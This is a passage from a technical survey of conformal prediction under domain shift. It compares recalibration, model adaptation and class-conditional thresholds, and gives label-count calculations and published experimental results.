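Overall coverage was between 89% and 92% for every method in the table. When only the threshold was updated, using 25 times as many labeled examples raised coverage of the hard cases by one point. The retrained model's 81% coverage of hard cases with 200 labeled examples is less impressive because it returned nearly four of the five possible labels on easy and hard cases alike. Auditing distinguished between easy and hard cases much better. With 1,000 labeled examples and adjusted probabilities, its sets averaged 3.87 labels on hard cases and 1.31 on easy ones.

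A single threshold also becomes inefficient when hard cases are common. With 2,000 labeled examples, raising the shifted share from 10% to 40% increased the average set size from 1.21 labels to 4.93 when only the threshold changed. With adjusted probabilities, the average rose from 1.75 to 2.64, with 90% coverage. Once hard cases exceed the allowed 10% of misses, a single threshold has to cover many of them, which enlarges the sets for easy cases too.

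The real-data experiments mixed 90% familiar images with 10% shifted ones. The shifted images came from another hospital for the Camelyon17 tumor data and were photographs with severely altered contrast for CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues estimated the old model's reliability on each test image from its accuracy on the 50 most similar images in a separate labeled collection. The table gives coverage where this estimate was at most one-third, then average set size over all cases.

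| Method | Camelyon17, 200 labels | Camelyon17, 2,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 200 labels | CIFAR-10, 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold only | 18%, 1.03 | 24%, 1.04 | 49%, 1.97 | 46%, 1.93 |
| Retrained model | 86%, 1.39 | 91%, 1.13 | 91%, 9.14 | 81%, 5.59 |
| Audit, adjusted probabilities | 64%, 1.07 | 90%, 1.03 | 85%, 3.90 | 89%, 3.53 |
| Audit, one cutoff | 41%, 1.05 | 86%, 1.05 | 78%, 2.80 | 70%, 2.71 |
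| Audit, five cutoffs | 75%, 1.12 | 88%, 1.06 | 87%, 3.84 | 80%, 2.70 |

Retraining did better on the tumor images than on the synthetic data. It had the best coverage of the hardest images at four of the five label counts tested. With 2,000 labels, its sets for those images covered 91% with an average of 1.21 classes per set, while the five-cutoff audit covered 88% with 1.86, usually by returning both classes. A retrained model can learn the right answer for a hard image, whereas calibrating by reliability can only enlarge the set. Retraining's sets were larger on average because of the easy images, which make up most of the data.

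On CIFAR-10, retraining was much less useful, but auditing also had a drawback. Adjusting the probabilities with 200 labeled images increased the average size of the prediction set for the most reliable images from 1.5 labels to 2.9.

The comparison probably understates what adaptation can do with few labels. The retrained model was a full-size network fitted to half of the target labels, or only 100 labels at the smallest sample size. With so few, a user would more naturally refit only the network's last layer, which Zhou and colleagues did not test.

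They name the audit model's quality as the method's main limitation. A good audit model is hard to train with very few labels, and dividing the labels makes this harder. Calibration by group has a similar problem. Suppose a user has 100 labels, half the labels go to calibration, and 18% of cases are hard. The calibration half then contains nine hard cases on average, which is the minimum needed for a finite threshold at 90% coverage. There is a more than 40% chance that it contains fewer than nine, which would make a separate threshold for the hard cases infinite.

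Zhou and colleagues also offer a procedure for choosing between auditing and retraining. It sets aside a quarter of the calibration half to compare the two methods' coverage on unreliable cases. With 200 labels, that quarter is only 25 labels, and perhaps four or five of them are for unreliable cases. The procedure defaults to retraining unless a statistical test favors auditing, and with so few cases the test rarely will.

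### Full conformal prediction uses every label twice

Full conformal prediction includes the test case in the fit, so it doesn't need to divide the labels between adapting the model and calibrating it.

1. Pick a candidate answer and add the new input, with that answer, to the n labeled cases.
2. Fit the model to all n + 1 cases and score each of them.
3. Include the candidate if its score is among the k smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
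4. Repeat for every other candidate answer.

When the candidate is the true answer, the test case influences the model in the same way as the labeled cases, so fitting lowers the scores of all n + 1 cases alike. As long as the fit doesn't depend on the order of the cases, the scores are exchangeable and marginal coverage holds.

This approach requires a lot of computation. With ten classes and 1,000 test cases, the user has to fit the model 10,000 times. The PAC rule also does not apply, because it is specific to the split method.

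Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues make the fits fast enough for medical vision-language models, which convert images and text descriptions into comparable lists of numbers. They leave the large model unchanged and adapt only a simple classifier on top of it. For each class, the classifier adds the numbers for that class's labeled images to those for its text description. It then gives the highest probability to the class whose total best matches the new image's numbers. Adding a candidate case changes only one total, so each fit is almost instantaneous. On a skin tissue dataset with 16 classes and 30,000 test images, this took 30 milliseconds per image, or about 15 minutes in total. An ordinary iterative fit would have taken at least 2.8 seconds per image, or about 23 hours.

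They tested the method on nine datasets of tissue, retina and chest X-ray images, with 4 to 19 classes and up to 16 labels per class. Its prediction sets were up to 27% smaller than those from split conformal prediction, which left the model unadapted and used the same labels only for calibration. Average coverage stayed near the target.

Coverage still fell short on some datasets, including one for grading prostate cancer, and split conformal prediction with the unadapted model fell short there too. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that their labeled samples had equal numbers from each class, but the test data did not. The labeled samples were therefore not random samples of future cases, and full conformal prediction cannot correct for that.

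### Cross-validation needs fewer fits

Cross-validation, which meta-XB relies on, also uses every label for both adapting the model and calibrating it. With 100 labels, leaving out one at a time requires 100 fits, which are then reused for every future case.

Saving labels this way weakens the coverage guarantee. The best-known version, the jackknife+, guarantees only 1 − 2α coverage, or 80% for a nominal 90%, although its actual coverage is usually close to nominal. Meta-XB keeps the full 1 − α guarantee but produces larger prediction sets. Zhou and colleagues suggest using cross-validation so that auditing needs fewer labels, but leave this to future work.

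### Training the model to give smaller sets

Most training methods aim for accuracy, but accuracy doesn't fully determine the size of a prediction set. *CP-JDOT* (Giannopoulos, Shen and Zavlanos, 2026) trains a classifier directly to produce small sets, using labeled source data, a few labeled target cases and many unlabeled target inputs. Each round of training has three steps.

1. Compute a temporary threshold from the scores of the labeled target cases.
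2. Match source cases to similar unlabeled target cases by optimal transport, and give each target case the labels of its matches as pseudo-labels.
3. Adjust the model so that the temporary prediction sets contain the pseudo-labels but few other labels, while also fitting the source labels and bringing the two domains' internal representations closer together.

The temporary threshold only guides training. The final threshold comes from separate labeled target cases, so errors in the pseudo-labels can enlarge the prediction sets without invalidating the coverage guarantee.

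Giannopoulos and colleagues compared CP-JDOT with ordinary training on the source and target labels and with six methods for adapting a classifier to a new domain. The table gives the average number of labels per set when a label's score is one minus its probability. Office-Home has 65 classes of everyday objects and DomainNet126 has 126. Both cover several visual styles, such as photographs and clip art.

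| Dataset | Target training labels per class | Coverage target | Ordinary training | Best other method | CP-JDOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 1 | 95% | 12.06 | 10.31 | 9.99 |
| Office-Home | 3 | 95% | 9.30 | 8.06 | 7.70 |
| DomainNet126 | 1 | 95% | 13.81 | 11.13 | 10.69 |
| DomainNet126 | 3 | 95% | 12.34 | 9.96 | 9.44 |
| Skin lesions | 10 | 90% | 2.49 | 1.58 | 1.52 |

CP-JDOT's sets were 3% to 5% smaller than those of the best other method. With another common score, which adds up the probabilities of the most likely classes, they were 7% to 9% smaller. On Office-Home, extra labels helped more than the choice of method. Ordinary training with three labels per class gave smaller sets than CP-JDOT with one.

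An ablation experiment confirmed that higher accuracy can come with larger prediction sets. On one Office-Home task, replacing the conformal parts of the training objective with a standard classification loss raised accuracy from 79.9% to 81.4% but enlarged the average set from 3.17 labels to 3.57.

Training can also control which labels appear together in a prediction set, which a threshold can't do. A modified objective discouraged sets that contained both benign and malignant skin lesions. On the dataset with the most such sets, their share fell from 38% to 9%. The modified objective also made the average set 10% to 20% larger across the skin datasets.

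The label counts in the table omit the calibration labels, which were half of each target test set. Office-Home has 65 classes, so a user with only 65 labels who trained on one per class would have none left for calibration.

The temporary threshold also requires at least ⌈1/α⌉ − 1 training labels. On a skin task with seven classes, CP-JDOT could not train for 97.5% coverage with 21 or 35 labels, because it needed at least 39. At 95% coverage, 21 labels were just enough, but the prediction sets were larger than those of the strongest other method. Giannopoulos and colleagues recommend CP-JDOT only when there are comfortably more than 1/α training labels.

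### Three ways to divide 100 labels

The company with ten machine types can calculate the effect of a division of its labels in advance. Suppose the old model's biases are normally distributed across types with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the noise within each type, and future cases come from all ten types equally often. Without a correction, the standard deviation of the errors is √2, or about 1.41. With m correction labels per type, it is √(1 + 1/m).

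The table assumes a 90% coverage target. The half-widths are approximate. They assume normal errors and set coverage to its expected value for the rank in parentheses. The PAC column is for 95% confidence.

| Labels for correction / calibration | Standard deviation of error | Half-width, ordinary rule | Chance of coverage below 80%, ordinary rule | Half-width, PAC rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 | 1.41 | 2.33 (91st) | 0.2% | 2.78 (96th) |
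| 50 / 50 | 1.10 | 1.81 (46th) | 1.8% | 2.26 (49th) |
| 80 / 20 | 1.06 | 1.77 (19th) | 7% | Infinite |

Using half the labels for the correction makes the ordinary intervals 22% narrower and the PAC intervals 19% narrower. Moving another 30 labels to the correction narrows the ordinary intervals by only about 2% more. It also nearly quadruples the chance of coverage below 80% and leaves fewer than the 29 labels the PAC rule needs. The even split is therefore the best of the three here.

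If the biases are small, the company should not correct them this way. For example, if the biases have a standard deviation of 0.3 across types, the old model's errors have a standard deviation of 1.04, and a correction from five labels per type would raise it to 1.10. In general, subtracting the average of m errors helps only if the variance of the biases exceeds 1/m.

Full conformal prediction could use all 100 labels both to adapt the model and to calibrate it. With ten labels per type, its half-width would be about 1.73, slightly narrower than with the even division, but it would not have a PAC guarantee.

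The company may not know how large the biases are. It can set aside 50 labels for calibration and use cross-validation on the other 50 to test whether the correction reduces errors. If it doesn't, the company can keep the old model and calibrate it on the reserved 50 labels, and the guarantee will still hold. It should not add the other 50 to the calibration set, because it used them to choose the model.

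## Protecting every class, not only the average

Recalibrating restores average coverage in the new domain, and adapting the model can shrink the prediction sets, but neither guarantees 90% coverage within each class. A rare class has little effect on the average, so a predictor can miss most of that class's cases and still meet the 90% guarantee on average.

### How 90% coverage can hide a missed class

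Suppose 10% of target scans show a tumor. The true labels' scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for normal scans and between 0.8 and 1.8 for tumor scans, which are harder for the model to classify. A single threshold of 0.98 then covers 90% of all scans.

| True class | Share of scans | Coverage at 0.98 | Threshold that covers 90% of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 98% | 0.90 |
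| Tumor | 10% | 18% | 1.70 |

When overall coverage is exactly on target, the two classes' errors have to cancel out:

rare-class shortfall = common-class surplus × (common share / rare share).

Here the surplus is 8 points and the ratio is 9, so the shortfall is 72 points.

*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) uses this identity to explain results on four collections of molecules. Overall coverage met the 90% target, but coverage of the minority class fell steeply as that class became rarer.

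| Property predicted | Share of rarer class | Its coverage, one threshold | Its coverage, one threshold per class | Labels per set, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme inhibition | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| Entry into the brain | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
| Stress response in cells | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

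These experiments split each collection at random, so a new domain did not cause the low coverage. The last column shows the average number of labels per set after correction. With two classes, an average of 1.75 means that at least three-quarters of the sets contain both labels.

### A separate threshold for each class

Mondrian calibration, the remedy in the table, runs the ordinary conformal procedure once per class. The user groups the calibration cases by true class and computes a threshold q_y from the scores of each class y. The prediction set for a new input x includes y if s(x, y) ≤ q_y. A test case whose true class is y is exchangeable with the calibration cases of that class, so the rank proof applies within each class and gives class-conditional coverage of at least 1 − α. Overall coverage is therefore at least 1 − α for any mix of classes.

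Calibrating each class separately multiplies the number of labels needed by the number of classes. At 90% coverage, each class needs at least nine labels to get a finite threshold, so 60 classes need at least 540. A class with fewer than nine labels has an infinite threshold and appears in every prediction set.

Meeting this minimum still leaves many thresholds too low. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) points out that with ten labels in a class, its coverage falls below 80% in about 11% of samples. With 60 such classes, about six would fall below 80%, and the chance that none would is about 0.1%.

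### A labeled audit for all classes at once

Han and colleagues proved that unlabeled inputs cannot determine these thresholds without further assumptions. They also give a procedure, called a target audit, for setting the thresholds with labels. It applies the PAC rule within each class, at a much stricter confidence level than a single threshold would need.

1. Collect labeled target cases at random within each class. Let m be the number in a given class.
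2. Allow each of the K classes a failure probability of δ/(2K).
3. In each class, use the PAC threshold for that failure probability, which is infinite if the class has too few labels.

The chance that at least one class falls short is at most the sum of the K separate chances, which is δ/2. The other half of δ bounds the chance that any threshold is much too high.

As with a single PAC threshold, a finite threshold requires the largest score to qualify, which here means (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ/(2K). Solving for m gives

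m ≥ ln(2K/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α)).

For K = 60, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, this is ln(2,400)/ln(1/0.9) = 7.783/0.1054 = 73.9. The audit therefore needs 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in all.

| Classes | Audit minimum per class | Audit total | Total for ordinary class thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 84 | 18 |
| 10 | 57 | 570 | 90 |
| 60 | 74 | 4,440 | 540 |
| 345 | 91 | 31,395 | 3,105 |

The minimum per class grows only with the logarithm of K, so the total grows mainly because there are more classes to label. A user who needs only the coverage guarantee can allow each class δ/K instead of δ/(2K), which lowers the minimum per class from 74 to 68 when there are 60 classes.

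### The cost of accurate thresholds

With 74 labels per class, each threshold is the largest of 74 scores, and expected coverage is 74/75, or 98.7%. Such high coverage usually means large prediction sets. Han and colleagues therefore also ask how many labels it takes to bring every threshold within ε of the correct one, the smallest that covers 1 − α of its class. At a fixed confidence level, the total is of order

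K ε⁻² log K.

Suppose the user wants all 60 classes to have coverage between 90% and 95%, with 95% confidence. By a normal approximation, the audit would need roughly 1,200 labels per class, or about 72,000 in all.

The upper bound comes from the audit. As with a single threshold, keeping the error within ε takes on the order of ε⁻² labels. The audit also has to keep the chance of a larger error below about δ/K in each class. This chance falls exponentially as m grows, so the stricter requirement raises the number of labels needed per class by only a factor of log K. Multiplying by the K classes gives the total.

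To prove the lower bound, Han and colleagues arrange the classes in pairs. In each pair, a hidden coin flip decides which class has slightly higher scores. The difference is just large enough that thresholds accurate to within ε would reveal every coin flip. With n labels in a pair, the chance that any method gets the coin flip wrong is at least of order exp(−Cε²n) for some constant C. Getting all K/2 right requires this chance to be at most of order 1/K, so n must be at least of order ε⁻² log K. Summed over all pairs, this matches the upper bound.

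The audit's coverage guarantee holds for any score distribution, as long as the labels are independent draws within each class. The result about accuracy needs more:

- The scores in each class must have a continuous distribution, with a density that stays above some positive value just above the correct threshold. Without this, a threshold could have nearly the right coverage and still be far from the correct value. If the user measures error in coverage instead, continuity is enough.
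- The lower bound assumes that the user fixes the number of labels in each class beforehand. It does not rule out savings from deciding where to label next as results arrive.
- Both bounds concern thresholds. The lower bound does not carry over to the average size of the prediction sets.

The formula is also too rough for deciding how many labels to collect. In simulations, the audit needed between 0.84 and 2.2 times ε⁻² log(K/δ) labels to succeed 90% of the time.

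### Waiting for rare classes

The counts above apply when the user can request cases of a particular class. Often, though, cases arrive in a mixed stream, and the user learns the class of each one only by labeling it. If a disease accounts for 1% of scans, finding 74 examples takes 7,400 labels on average.

Han and colleagues simulated this with 345 classes, where the audit needs 91 labels per class. A user who could choose how many labels to collect from each class would need 31,395 labels to get a finite threshold for every class. When the same number of labels came instead from a stream in which the most common class was ten times as common as the rarest, 59% of the thresholds were infinite on average.

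In all four class mixes tested, the chance that every threshold was finite reached 90% once the stream was long enough to contain, on average, 1.5 times the required number of cases from the rarest class. The ten-to-one mix therefore requires about 184,000 labels, nearly six times as many as when the user can choose the classes.

It is safer to draw the rare-class sample at random from a register of confirmed diagnoses, provided that the register includes the difficult cases. Searching the stream for cases that the model predicts to be in the rare class needs fewer labels, but it would fill the sample with cases the model classifies well. Their scores are low, so the threshold would be too low.

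### Source thresholds under real shifts

Separate source thresholds for each class stay valid under pure label shift but can become invalid under other shifts. Han and colleagues tested them on six real or simulated shifts with a 90% target. Three of the shifts used NTU-60, a collection of recordings of people performing 60 kinds of action. Each cell in the table compares using one source threshold for all classes with using a separate source threshold for each class.

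| Shift | Classes | Overall coverage | Average of the weakest tenth of classes | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU-60, new people | 60 | 88% → 88% | 74% → 81% | 70% → 77% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
| NTU-60, new camera angle | 60 | 92% → 93% | 83% → 90% | 80% → 88% | 4.2 → 5.2 |
| NTU-60 to N-UCLA, new sensor | 5 | 50% → 49% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, added noise | 100 | 84% → 82% | 56% → 71% | 39% → 67% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
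| Office-Home, clip art to photographs | 65 | 98% → 97% | 82% → 89% | 19% → 86% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 345 | 97% → 95% | 87% → 78% | 46% → 62% | 4.9 → 13.9 |

Separate thresholds helped the weakest classes in four of the six shifts but made the prediction sets somewhat larger. The result is most striking on Office-Home, where a single threshold had 98% coverage overall but only 19% in one class.

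Separate source thresholds made no real difference in the shift from NTU-60 to N-UCLA, which was recorded with a different sensor. Overall coverage stayed near 50%, and for one of the five actions the prediction sets almost never contained the right answer. On DomainNet, coverage of the worst class rose by 16 points, but average coverage for the weakest tenth of classes fell by 9 points and the sets nearly tripled in size. The source thresholds alone are not enough to predict which outcome will occur.

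### When target labels overtake source thresholds

A few target labels can do worse than many source labels, even though the target labels come from the right distribution. Han and colleagues compared the two on NTU-60 with new people, using ordinary class thresholds. With 19 target labels per class, the weakest tenth of classes averaged 75.7% coverage, compared with 79.3% for source thresholds. The target-based prediction sets were also larger, with 7.0 labels instead of 4.6. Target labels began to outperform source labels at about 42 per class, or roughly 2,500 in all.

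Sampling variation explains the poor result with 19 labels per class. Coverage in each class follows Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 90%, but the lowest tenth of that distribution averages about 76%. The source thresholds used about 334 labels per class, so they varied much less, and on this shift their bias was small enough that they did better. From NTU-60 to N-UCLA, where the source thresholds missed one class almost entirely, far fewer target labels would probably have been enough to beat them.

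The audit protects against this variation but produces larger sets. The last column of this table compares its sets on NTU-60 with those from ordinary class thresholds computed from the same number of target labels.

| Labels per class | Labels in all | Audit threshold | Expected coverage in each class | Set size relative to ordinary thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 4,740 | Largest score | 98.8% | 4.4 times |
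| 99 | 5,940 | 2nd largest | 98.0% | 2.9 times |
| 149 | 8,940 | 4th largest | 97.3% | 2.3 times |

### Sharing thresholds among similar classes

Few users can collect thousands of labels, so most have to give up some protection for individual classes. They can, for example, give several classes the same threshold. A hospital with 60 diagnoses could put them in two groups, urgent and routine, before seeing any scores. The audit would then need 42 labels per group instead of 74 per diagnosis. Coverage would hold on average within the urgent group, but a rare urgent disease could still have low coverage.

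Ding and colleagues choose the groups from data, so that classes with similar scores share a threshold.

1. Use part of the calibration data to compute several quantiles of the scores in each class, such as the 50th, 60th and 90th percentiles.
2. Group classes with similar quantiles using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Use the rest of the calibration data to compute one threshold per cluster.
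4. Give classes with too few labels for clustering a threshold computed from all classes together.

Setting one threshold per cluster guarantees 1 − α coverage on average within each cluster. If the score distributions of any two classes in a cluster differ by at most ε in Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, coverage in each class is at least 1 − α − ε. With a few dozen labels per class, the user can't measure ε precisely. Classes that receive the overall threshold, often the rarest, have no coverage guarantee of their own.

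Ding and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with no change of domain. Each cell gives the average distance between a class's measured coverage and the 90% target, followed by the average number of labels per set.

| Average calibration labels per class | One threshold | One per class | One per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 points, 1.9 | 7.7 points, 354 | 4.9 points, 2.5 |
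| 20 | 5.2 points, 1.9 | 5.4 points, 23 | 3.9 points, 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3 points, 1.9 | 3.4 points, 5.1 | 3.1 points, 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2 points, 1.9 | 2.8 points, 4.2 | 2.8 points, 2.7 |

The sets in the first row contain 354 labels mostly because some classes have too few labeled examples. When the average is ten examples per class, roughly a third of the classes get fewer than nine by chance, and each of those classes appears in every set. Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold when most classes have fewer than ten examples, a threshold for each cluster of classes at around 20 to 75 examples per class, and a separate threshold for each class once even the rarest has at least 100.

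Even 20 labels per class means 20,000 labels on ImageNet. A user with plentiful source data could learn the clusters from source scores and use the target labels only to set thresholds. The guarantee within each cluster would still hold, because its proof requires only that the clusters be chosen independently of the calibration labels. With 60 classes in six clusters, finite thresholds for 90% coverage would take 54 labels instead of 540. However, classes with similar scores in the source may no longer have similar scores in the target.

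### Classes with very few labels or none

*Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) points out that clustering still divides the calibration data, which is a particular problem when a few classes supply most of the labels. Several newer methods avoid this division by weakening the guarantee further.

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, keep a single threshold but change the score. They divide the model's probability for each class by the class's share of the training data, which makes rare classes easier to include. On Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of photographs of 1,081 plant species, the ordinary score left 421 species with coverage below 50%. The adjusted score reduced this to 180 and raised the average set size from 1.57 labels to 2.57. Using a separate threshold for each species left none below 50%, but the average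 set contained 780 labels. The adjusted score guarantees only marginal coverage, so no individual species is guaranteed the target coverage.

The same paper proposes setting each class's threshold between the overall threshold and the class's own. With 99% of the weight on the class's own threshold, the average prediction set shrank from 780 labels to 7.6. The proven marginal coverage is only 1 − 2α, or 80% when the target is 90%, although measured coverage was close to 90%.

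SPI, the method from Bashari and colleagues that borrows source scores, is another option. It guarantees a minimum coverage for every class, though that minimum is below the nominal level.

*Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) uses the classifier's weights to predict thresholds for classes with no calibration labels. Classes whose weights lie close together are easy to confuse and tend to need higher thresholds. The method learns this relation from classes that have labels, applies a weakened version of it to every class, and then recalibrates with a single constant. On 300 ImageNet classes with their calibration labels removed, it raised coverage of the worst class by 5.8 points (95% interval 0.6 to 11.0) at the same average set size.

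The method's guarantee holds on average across the classes that have calibration labels, so it doesn't apply to the classes the method is meant to help. There is also little evidence that the method works in a new domain. When the thresholds came from clean images and the test images were distorted, the average improvement was only 0.3 points.

### Checking coverage class by class

Without a guarantee for each class, a user would want to measure each class's coverage, but this takes many labels too. Suppose all 60 classes have a true coverage of 90%, and the user checks 20 cases from each. About 93% of the time, at least one class would appear to have coverage of 75% or less by chance.

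Octadion and colleagues found a similar limit on ImageNet. With fewer than about 35 test cases per class, they could not show an improvement in the worst class, even when they chose thresholds using the test labels. The median class has three held-out cases in Pl@ntNet-300K and two in iNaturalist-2018, another collection of species photographs. A method may therefore help the worst class on these datasets even if the results show no improvement.

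*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that pools all the test cases and trains a classifier to predict, from the input, whether the prediction set contains the true label. If coverage were 90% for every kind of input, no classifier could do better on average than always predicting a 90% chance. If the classifier does better on cases held out from its training, that is evidence that coverage is uneven. The check compares coverage across kinds of input rather than true classes, so it can miss a poorly covered class whose cases look like those of a common one.
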